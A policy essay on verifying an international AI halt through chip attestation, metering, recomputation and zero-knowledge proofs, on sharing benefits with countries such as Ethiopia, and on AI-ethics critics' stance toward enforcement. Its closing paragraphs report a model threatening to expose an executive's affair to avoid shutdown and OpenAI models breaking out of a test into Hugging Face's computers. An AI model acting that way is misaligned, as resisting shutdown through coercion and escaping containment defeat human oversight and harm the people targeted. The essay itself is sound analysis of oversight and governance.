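Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which program a chip is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that an approved party has signed its system software, then loads a program into protected memory that even the chip's owner can't read. The chip hashes the software and signs the hash with its key. An inspector abroad can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip ran that program. If the program was a safety test, the inspector also learns the result, but not the contents of the model.

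The British government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, was written mainly at the think tank RAND.

The key never leaves the chip, but the manufacturer certifies it and usually also approves the system software. Nvidia makes the H100, so China would have to trust an American firm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could approve the software instead, but the chip's owner would then have to trust them. Ansari adds that the H100's protection doesn't extend to jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs, though Nvidia has suggested that a later generation would support them.

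Inspectors also want to keep their tests secret, because a developer who knows the questions can prepare a model to pass. Baker and colleagues would protect the developer by releasing only a very short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This protects a model with billions of weights much better than it protects a person, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of a million. An inspector who could run secret tests on a newspaper's archive might therefore identify a source. To prevent this, the newspaper, or someone it trusts, would need to see the questions first, but Baker and colleagues concede that showing the tests makes cheating easier.

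### Metering and sealed processors

On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip would track an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until its owner supplied a new license signed by the issuing authority. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In a similar scheme from RAND, a chip with an expired license would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

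Metering protects privacy well because the authority learns only how much computing each owner asks for, not its purpose. But metering also gives outsiders great power over the owner, because the authority holds the signing key and can stop a chip by not renewing its license.

An inspector also learns little more from a bare count than from a cloud bill, though the count is harder to falsify. Neither distinguishes many small training runs from one that needed approval.

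A guarantee processor is a small, separate processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case. Because it handles every instruction and all the data, it can sign statements such as the size of a single training run, or that the training data matched a particular hash. It could also certify that the chip did not perform a certain operation. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

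An inspector would receive only the signed statements. The owner would have to trust the processor, which has access to everything, so Petrie and his co-authors recommend building it from published designs that anyone can check. The processor's operating licenses could require approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari reports that Petrie and his co-authors are confident some version would work, but that early versions might have to compromise on security. They also think fully automatic checking inside the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

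### Recomputing samples at a trusted site

Training a model adjusts its weights in a long series of small steps. A developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a hash of each copy and of the data used in between. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random. The developer sends the saved copies and data for those intervals to a trusted site, where other chips repeat that part of the training. If the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones, the developer probably did the training it declared.

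Rivals could share such a site by dividing control of it. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors would supply and guard the chips, so the developer couldn't fake the results. The developer would control the doors and cables, so that little information beyond the verdict could leave. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. Neither side would hold a key to the other's data. Both designs would rely on guards, locks and equipment inspections, which people can get past by bribery or deception.

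Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a fraction *p* of a developer's records is false, a random sample of *k* records will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, however many records there are. About 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a developer who falsified one record in a thousand.

Low thresholds are also a problem under this formula because they require many more checks. A data center with 100,000 H100s performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a month. If it hid a forbidden run behind false records, each record covered the same amount of computing, and checking a false record always exposed it, a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, would be about 0.4 percent of the month's work. About 830 checks would find it 96 percent of the time. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the approval level, would take about 83,000 checks for the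 same chance of detection, so a hundred times as much of the data center's work, including its customers' data, would have to pass through the trusted site.

A developer could also leave a training run out of its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes catching this with a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fiber would give the data center an identical copy of whatever the inspectors received, so the company could confirm that nothing else got out. The inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and require the company to send the original data to a privacy-preserving facility for checking. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made.

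The device would not stop a secret training run, but it would make the finished model very hard to send out over the cables. Cankaya and colleagues had not built it by June 2026. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design by Cankaya and colleagues creates a privacy risk of its own. To answer a challenge, the company has to keep everything it hashed for as long as the agreement requires. They assume most of the traffic is customers using language models, so the company would store people's conversations. The inspectors would see none of them, but a court or police force could order the company to hand them over. Keeping those records would also break the promise in Plan A of zero data retention for some consumer services.

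### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes hashes of its model and data. Its computers then perform the calculation and produce a short proof that the hashed inputs led to the stated result. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The hospital in São Paulo could in principle prove that its training run stayed under 10^22 FLOP without sharing any scans.

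This method requires no inspectors, sealed case or neutral site, and nobody needs a key to the data. Some versions depend on an initial setup that produces secret numbers. The participants must destroy these numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. Ansari notes that Yonadav Shavit thought the method too inefficient for large training runs and suggested a jointly trusted cluster instead. Researchers have made more progress with proofs about tests of finished models. A proof also covers only the calculation it describes, so the hospital could prove that one model was small enough, but not that it had trained no others.

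### How ready the methods are

Ansari's 2026 paper sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, attestation built on existing commercial features |
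| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | On-chip metering, guarantee processors, proof of training by recomputation, off switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari's central finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The main exception is physical inspection, which Ansari considers well suited to treaties and ready now. This is bad for privacy, because sending people into data centers is the most intrusive of these options. The ratings are one author's reading of public research, and secret work may be further along.

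Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop new features inside chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If the work had started in 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Such features depend on chipmaking being concentrated, and Ansari guesses that this concentration could end anywhere between about 2032 and 2036.

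Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that governments can't yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even while deliberately assuming bad conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. They describe two ways to verify the rules, one using the attestation features already in some chips and one using new devices attached to network cables. They expect much less success with rules for AI weapons, because few armies would let outsiders examine them.

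The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Ansari's timeline is for features inside new chips, which spread only as owners replace old ones. Harack and colleagues rely partly on separate devices that owners could add to existing chips, and think these might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. But they say many questions about the difficulty and cost of the network version remain open.

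Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in August 2026 that no AI verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. They want a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to build a pilot data center whose work outsiders can verify. They also propose a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their computers, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. This would test the technology much better than a laboratory demonstration in which nobody is trying to cheat.

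A halt adopted in the next year or two would therefore have to begin with inspectors, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues say that methods based on people need relatively little preparation. They also recommend using up to six independent layers of verification, so that one catches what another misses. This makes sense for security, but privacy-preserving devices might then add to the intrusive methods instead of replacing them. A treaty could prevent this by ending each intrusive method once a private alternative had passed agreed tests.

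### Who may switch chips off

If the technology works, it would answer much of the objection that inspectors would read private data. It would do less about the other powers critics fear, such as the power to shut down computers. If several governments share the signing key, the result depends on what happens when they disagree. If chips stop unless every government renews their licenses, any one government can shut down everybody's computers by not renewing. If chips keep running unless every government votes to stop them, a violator can protect itself by voting no. Requiring a majority avoids both extremes, although a country with few allies could still lose its hospitals' computers in a political dispute. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority and notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down a country's reactors remotely.

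Baker and colleagues offer a milder option. A country's own chips would issue its licenses, and foreign inspectors would only monitor how many were issued. The inspectors could detect a violation but would have to respond through diplomacy or sanctions.

### Finding hidden chips

All these methods check declared computers. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design, and Fist and colleagues say that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centers. They would have intelligence agencies look for such data centers using satellites, informants and records of chip sales. Baker and colleagues would also track random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

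Searching for smuggled chips would matter less if chips had a strong off switch, because a chip that stops without a license is useless in a secret warehouse. A treaty that drops the off switch to answer objections to remote shutdown would therefore need more police searches, which also draw objections. Neither keeping nor dropping the switch helps with the millions of chips already sold without one.

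How intrusive the search is also depends on the threshold. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, and warn that checking smaller amounts could mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days perform about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. MIRI's approval threshold is a thousand times lower, so Baker and colleagues' optimism about verification doesn't extend to a halt as strict as MIRI's.

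### Watching researchers

Hashes and sealed processors cannot show what a researcher is thinking about, so these methods give almost no privacy protection to the scientists whom MIRI's research restrictions would cover. Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They would limit interviews to agreed topics and let employees check some of their employer's claims in confidence. They say that reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

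Governments could monitor fairly few people if they watched only the leading companies. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But monitoring a company can involve reading a great deal about its staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could question employees and direct AI agents to search large amounts of company data for possible violations. An agent that reported only violations would expose less than a human reader. Employees would still know that their messages were being read, which can discourage honest argument even if no person sees them.

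### Function creep

Privacy-preserving verification could make some kinds of function creep easier. Baker and colleagues point out that the same equipment could verify almost any rule about models, data or code, and their examples include military limits and norms of truthfulness as well as safety rules. A government could therefore use it to enforce a rule against training models on banned books. The censorship would work even if no official ever read the developer's data, because confidentiality doesn't limit what the government may forbid.

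Simple devices help protect privacy. A meter that can only count operations can't be used to search for banned books, but a guarantee processor that accepts new rules can. Harack and colleagues favor narrow-purpose hardware that both sides can examine, mainly because it is easier to trust, but its narrow purpose would also make it harder to misuse. The law has to provide the remaining protection through a fixed list of rules, published tests wherever possible, and courts that can stop an unauthorized test.

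### Whether engineering can remove the conflict

Ansari argues that the conflicts over privacy, sovereignty and abuse of power "cannot be resolved through better engineering alone", and that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension".

The claim about privacy is too strong. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can give complete proof of a single declared calculation and reveal nothing else. These proofs take a lot of computation, but engineers can reduce it. Harack and colleagues similarly describe an ideal system that would verify every computation without leaking information, and think serious effort could come close to it. They also hope that rivals who can inspect each other's tools might solve the problem of who watches the watchers. This works best among "competent actors", meaning governments with the experts to find a hidden flaw.

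Ansari is right about sovereignty and abuse. Engineers can choose how many keys a chip has, but governments decide who gets the keys. Harack and colleagues largely agree, since they list where to put verification sites and how much hardware to regulate among the political choices that states would have to make.

Verification could also reduce restrictions that already exist. Fist and colleagues argue that it would let governments limit only the most dangerous work instead of using large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it would have less reason to ban sales to whole countries. An Indian or Kenyan company might accept a monitoring device on its machines to get chips it otherwise couldn't buy. But this reasoning depends on Washington withholding chips for security reasons,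 and its recent use of licenses to bargain for investment suggests that verified good behavior might not be enough.

Smaller countries would also depend on other countries' checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States. That is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals. If they agreed to ignore each other's violations, Brazil would have no independent way to find out, even though its hospitals would still be proving their compliance to both. Brazilian engineers could help inspect the neutral data center, and the treaty could give every member the hashes and test results. These would be small concessions that wouldn't require Washington or Beijing to reveal any code.

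## 2024 to 2026: sharing benefits with countries that accept a halt

Under a halt, benefit-sharing means giving countries money, computing power, skills or access to AI in return for accepting limits. This would require more of the United States and China than letting Brazil see test results, which would require almost nothing. Most of the proposals come from people who expected AI to keep improving, and some of these proposals would provide little if it stopped.

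### What a country could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, distinguishes sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing profits. It suggests a say in governance as a further form. A country considering a halt would also want to know which benefits it could keep if the provider stopped sharing them.

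| Form | What it offers | Main limit | If the giver stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything, including things unrelated to AI | Taxpayers and shareholders resist paying | The country keeps what it has already received |
| Use of a company's model online | Help with work, study and public services | Needs an internet connection | Access ends at once |
| A copy of an open-weight model | The same, plus the freedom to adapt it | Needs chips and engineers | The country keeps the copy |
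| Compute | Training and running local models | Little use without engineers and data | Cloud time ends, but chips on site keep working unless they have an off switch |
| Skills | Adapting, regulating and judging AI | Trained people emigrate | The skills stay if the people do |
| A vote | Influence over the limits themselves | Great powers don't want to be outvoted | The others would have to change the treaty |

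Several of these forms depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there, so there might be nobody to use donated chips. They also cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa that found 47 percent of city dwellers but only 12 percent of rural people had internet access. Money is more flexible, because a government could spend it on power lines first.

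### What the proposals promise

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Leung and others proposed in 2020. A company promises in advance to donate part of its profits once they pass a threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until it earned about $1.1 trillion a year, several times what any company earns now. A halt would make such profits much less likely, because nobody could build the systems that might earn them, so the clause offers almost nothing to a country that accepts one.

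Companies can also abandon such promises. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and pledged anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares.

Other plans would share the work of building AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international body with the sole right to develop advanced AI, which would distribute the benefits equitably among its member states. The paper argues that countries otherwise sidelined in the race could influence what the consortium built. But it concedes that fear of misuse might require "more selective participation criteria in practice", including security checks. Leading members could then exclude engineers from countries they distrusted, even if those countries' governments had helped create the laboratory.

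*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less exclusive "Frontier AI Collaborative". It would acquire or develop AI systems for people poorly served by companies, and work with local businesses and governments to adapt the systems to local needs. This part of the plan could go ahead under a halt with existing models. The more speculative part would give states legitimate access to powerful AI so that they felt less need to race. A halt would rule that out if it required stronger models.

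A shared computing center would fit a halt best. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A regional center could be both the benefit and the monitored site that MIRI's draft treaty requires for larger groups of chips. At Scher and colleagues' price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, not counting the building or electricity. A center that size could finish the largest permitted training run in about twelve days.

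The draft treaties themselves promise much less. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join, and their preamble speaks of preserving access to AI's benefits. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more specific:

- Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders have a presumption of refusal.
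- Members may make voluntary contributions to help one another use safe AI and build skills.
- Members get no access to models that others trained, unless the owner agrees.

The main benefit of joining is permission to buy chips, which most countries could buy before the treaty existed. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a possible form of coercion, in which leading states restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade and then offer to ease the restriction. Supporters of a halt can reply that the restriction has a safety purpose, which is a fair defense of imposing it but doesn't make lifting it a new benefit.

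The two drafts also differ in who pays. In Scher and colleagues' version, only the members of the governing council, at first the United States and China, fund the regular budget. In the website version, every member pays dues on a scale derived from the UN's. Ethiopia would pay nothing and have no vote under Scher and colleagues' draft, but would pay a little and have a vote under the website version.

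### What earlier bargains delivered

| Bargain | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cooperation by the IAEA | A voluntary fund with a recent target of about €90 million a year | Usually more than nine-tenths of the target |
| COVAX, the program for sharing COVID-19 vaccines | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | About 0.9 billion by then, and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Seabed mining under the 1982 Law of the Sea convention | A share of the proceeds, technology, and money for an international mining company | No proceeds by 2025, and governments dropped the duties to provide technology and money in 1994 |

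The IAEA has kept its promise of help, but the help is small, averaging around €600,000 a year for each of the about 150 countries and territories its fund supports. The agency pays for inspections mainly out of compulsory dues, at roughly €150 million a year, while its help to poorer members depends on donations. The website version of MIRI's treaty copies this arrangement, with dues for enforcement and donations for everything else.

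IAEA help is also a weak example of a reward for restraint, because Pakistan receives it without ever having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 2007 the agency's board cut back or froze 22 of its 55 projects in Iran over the country's nuclear program. The board's 35 member countries made that decision openly, which gave Iran more protection than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June 2026, when a secret letter from one government cut them off.

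COVAX required nothing of its poorer members in return for vaccines, so it is evidence only of whether rich countries deliver. It relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government stopped exports for months when infections surged in the spring of 2021. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Though its deliveries were late, COVAX still prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths.

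The shortage that hurt COVAX might be milder for AI under a halt, because a company can serve another user of an existing model at low cost, while a vaccine dose can be used only once. A halt would also free many of the chips that companies now use for training, and those chips could run models for poorer countries.

The seabed case is the most discouraging, because industrial countries waited until the terms changed. The convention called deep-sea minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and planned an international company, the Enterprise, to mine them for everyone's benefit. The United States refused to join, most other industrial countries held back, and the 1994 agreement removed the terms they disliked most. The authority that licenses mining still reserves some sites for developing countries, but a Canadian company gained access to several of them through subsidiaries that Nauru and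 Tonga sponsor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, outside the treaty.

Foreign aid has a similar record. Rich countries have long accepted a UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. The sums for AI are much smaller. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries, and the Trump administration closed the main US aid agency the following year.

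### A case: Ethiopia

Ethiopia has about 130 million people, and its output per person was roughly $1,270 in 2023. Suppose its government accepted the limits in MIRI's draft.

The cap on training would restrict Ethiopia little at first, because no Ethiopian company is close to training a leading model. Local developers would more likely adapt an open-weight model to Amharic or Oromo, which the draft allows within limits. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so a run just below the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP could pass about 24 billion tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters. That is probably more than all the Amharic text that developers have collected.

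The research restrictions could hurt more, because they cover cheaper ways to train AI and methods suited to ordinary computers. A university in Addis Ababa with a few ordinary computers would have good reason to study both. Dennis and colleagues recommend research on training with less data as an especially promising form of benefit-sharing because it lowers the cost of entry for everyone, but a strict halt would have to forbid some of that research for the same reason.

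Ethiopia's largest loss from a halt could be as a user of AI. If better models would have added half a percentage point to its annual growth, its economy would have been about 5 percent larger after ten years. For an economy of roughly $165 billion, that is about $8 billion a year, more than 10,000 times the average country's share of the IAEA's fund. Nobody knows whether better models would help that much, and Ethiopia may still have large benefits to gain from today's models.

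Cheap access to those existing models would be worth something, but less than its list price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is almost a fifth of what the average Ethiopian produces in a year. If it made that person 5 percent more productive, the gain would be about $64. A programmer in Addis Ababa would gain more, and a farmer without an internet connection would gain nothing. A million subscriptions at full price would cost $240 million and add perhaps $64 million in output, so the government would do better to take cash.

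The result changes at a lower price. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $55 a year. At that price, a subscription would roughly break even for the average Ethiopian worker. The cheaper plan also supports a caveat Dennis and colleagues raise about their own subject, that markets may spread AI so well that sharing schemes add little. A treaty that promised access at a price companies already charge would give countries nothing new.

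If the supplier withdrew the service after clinics and tax offices had come to depend on it, Ethiopia might be worse off than if it had never accepted the offer, as Dennis and colleagues warn. The damage would depend on preparation. Sixteen H100s, which the draft would let Ethiopia keep outside monitored sites, might produce 25,000 tokens a second from an open model with 70 billion parameters, enough to give about 140,000 people 5,000 tokens each over an eight-hour day. That would keep hospitals and ministries working but would not serve a million subscribers.

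A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring suppliers to leave a working copy of the model in the country, or to pay several years of support into a fund that no single government controls. Companies would resist handing over copies of their best models because thieves could steal them and nobody could recall them, and supporters of a halt would share that worry.

Ethiopia would have no good way to retaliate. It could threaten to leave the treaty, but it would then have to surrender any large chip clusters, and no leading country fears that Ethiopia will build superintelligence. Countries with chips, capital or many engineers, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, could demand generous terms. If benefit-sharing is meant to secure cooperation, the poorest countries will get the least, because the countries providing the benefits value their cooperation least.

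### Aid without control

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can reproduce dependence, and that calling AI's profits "benefits" hides how companies extracted them. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually not received a fair share of the resulting medicines. They expect the United States and China to use their offers to win allies, as countries have often used foreign aid, and they want countries such as India to use the size of their markets to demand better terms. The paper does not oppose sharing, and Wiaterek also co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

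Supporters of a halt answer that a country without a frontier program gives up little and escapes a danger it could never have stopped alone. Such a country does give up little by not building AI, but Ethiopians would miss the same future models as everyone else. The value of escaping the danger depends on its size. If a halt lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected gain for Ethiopia alone would be 1.3 million lives, and its government should sign without being paid. If the reduction were one in a million, the expected gain would be 130 lives, at a cost of perhaps $8 billion a year. Payment matters most to governments that are unsure how much a halt would reduce the danger.

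Benefit-sharing can therefore answer much of the complaint that a halt would leave poorer countries with the burdens and richer ones with the existing technology. Enough money, cheap access to that technology and a regional computing center could make many poorer countries better off than they are now. Past nuclear aid and vaccine sharing suggest that they would get some of this, but less than promised and later.

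Benefit sharing cannot answer the objection that two governments would control compute, because every service they provide is another they can withdraw. It may also increase surveillance. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify what recipients do with shared compute, to check that nobody trains a dangerous model, but they admit that such conditions undermine the independence that sharing is meant to promote. An Ethiopian hospital might then accept monitoring in exchange for free computing time, while a richer hospital could avoid monitoring by buying its own small cluster.

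A vote is the only form of sharing that directly addresses control. One vote among 190 would do little for Ethiopia, but poorer countries voting together could make the payments compulsory, as inspection dues already are.

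## 2023 to 2026: can critics want strong regulation and reject security enforcement?

Compulsory payments, like inspections, need somebody who can enforce them. AI-ethics critics also want rules that AI companies can't ignore, yet many of them reject the security powers a halt would rely on. A supporter of a halt could accuse them of wanting the result without the means. The charge has four premises:

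1. Some of these critics want binding rules to end the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. Binding rules need somebody who can see violations and stop them.
3. For AGI, that takes security powers such as chip tracking, foreign inspections and intelligence gathering.
4. The critics reject those powers.

Hardly anyone denies that rules need enforcement, so the dispute is about what these critics demand and whether only security powers could enforce it.

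### What the critics ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by its founder, Timnit Gebru, and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They ask for a law that makes companies disclose their training data and model design, label synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also want the people AI already affects, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say. They deny that the race to build larger models is inevitable, but they don't ask for a ban on AGI, because they consider "powerful digital minds" imaginary.

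Gebru came closer to asking for an end to AGI development in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. They argued that nobody can properly test an undefined, all-purpose system for safety, and urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. But they were appealing to researchers, whereas a law would have to define the systems it forbids.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, treats AGI as a story that helps companies raise money. Its *The AGI Mythology* calls the promise of transforming society central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment", and its *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) discusses AGI in a chapter called "AI's False Gods". The report's remedies include antitrust enforcement, more power for workers and regulatory guardrails, according to a summary by the Digital Government Hub. *Stanford, are you awake?*,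 a statement on a Stanford University website, recommends separate rules for each sector, with aviation and electricity as models, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*.

The linguist Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, are blunter. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, they mocked a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Sanders had hosted (Bender and Hanna 2026). Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that the real emergency was the technology industry's takeover of the US government. Bender also objected to the idea of a treaty, because governments in nuclear treaties make promises about their own conduct, whereas in an AI treaty they would be promising to regulate private companies. This objection is weak, because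 the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also committed governments to regulating private companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opens private chemical plants to international inspectors.

Few of these critics have asked for a law against pursuing AGI. The charge of inconsistency fits the campaign against new data centers better, because its members do want a binding stop.

### The campaign against data centers

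On December 8, 2025, more than 230 American organizations asked Congress to stop the approval and construction of all new data centers. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) lists their reasons as energy and water use and rising utility bills. By June 2026, more than 520 groups had joined the call, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Most of the reasons in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) concern pollution, prices and land. The others include lost jobs and economic concentration, but not superintelligence.

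Local governments acted sooner than Congress. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's office, reports that more than 100 communities had adopted moratoria by March 2026 and that 12 states were considering statewide ones. In a guide for campaigners, the AI Now Institute recommends state and regional moratoria. One of its examples is the electric utility AEP Ohio's pause on connecting new data centers to its grid, which lasted until July 2025.

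Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to impose a national moratorium on AI data centers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared such a measure to waving a "surrender flag" to China (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026), and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the bill's opponents were the ones trying to securitize the issue, by presenting a dispute about electricity and water as a contest for national survival.

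Most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea that month, but its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 17 a group of current and incoming House members called for the moratorium again. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, his counterpart on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a campaign page. President Trump, who promotes data centers, could still veto it.

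Sanders is a sponsor of both this bill and the September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, but the two would give officials very different work.

| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development for a time |
| What officials would examine | Construction, energy, water, emissions, wages and finances | The abilities of leading models, throughout their existence |
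| Who would enforce it | The Energy Department, with subpoenas and inspections | A new cabinet department |
| Penalties | None listed, but officials could withhold future permits | Dissolution of companies, and up to 20 years in prison |
| Other countries | A ban on exporting chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws | International agreements, backed by tools such as export controls |

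MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Bender and Hanna think that people who talk this way help the companies advertise, so Sanders now has allies on both sides of that disagreement.

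### Rules for companies and their products

The critics' simplest reply is that they want rules for companies and uses, which ordinary regulators can enforce. A company can't hide an AI product it sells to millions of people, so a regulator can buy the product and test it. Someone the product has harmed can sue and ask the court to order the company to hand over documents, and labor inspectors can talk to the workers who label the data. None of these people need to know who owns which chips, so the demands in DAIR's reply require no security powers and the charge of inconsistency fails against them.

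The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that ordinary officials can enforce even a binding stop. The bill covers sites above 20 megawatts, enough for very roughly 14,000 H100s, that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. It also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, so smaller sites might count. Inspectors would look for construction work, and the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, noise and wages. The bill doesn't require data centers to report what their customers compute, so officials would learn less about a hospital that uses cloud computing than its cloud company already knows.

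Ordinary regulators could also help end the pursuit of AGI. If AI Now is right that AGI is mainly a pitch to investors, a law could forbid companies to raise money for it. Financial regulators already read what companies tell investors, and a company can't easily hide a goal it has to advertise to them. But a military laboratory needs no investors, and a company with large profits from other products could fund the research itself and sell nothing until it succeeded. The reply therefore works for products and for AGI projects that depend on outside money, but not for a project that needs neither customers nor investors.

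### If superintelligence isn't near

Bender could reply differently. She said on the podcast that superintelligence is "never gonna happen", and if she is right, nobody needs a global watch to prevent it. If she is wrong, ordinary enforcement isn't enough. It works for harms that add up, but a harm that needs to happen only once calls for nearly perfect enforcement everywhere. Suppose 100 developers break a rule and regulators catch 95 of them. If the rule is against underpaying data workers, the harm falls by about 95 percent. But if the rule is against building superintelligence, and each developer who escapes has a 10 percent chance of building one that destroys civilization, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five who escape will do so (1 − 0.9^5).

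Critics who doubt the danger are being consistent, because they reject the premise that makes security powers seem necessary. Whether they are right depends on facts about AI. Hanna argued that companies' benchmark scores are poor evidence of how well models do real work, and Bender added that a model may have seen the test problems in training. Their criticism had merit for SWE-bench, the coding test Hanna had in mind. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version, in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of its problems.

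The panel's speakers described an experiment in which a model threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, and Bender answered that the model was only producing interactive fiction. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's computers. That break-in is far from superintelligence, but it is harder to dismiss as fiction because the computers were real.

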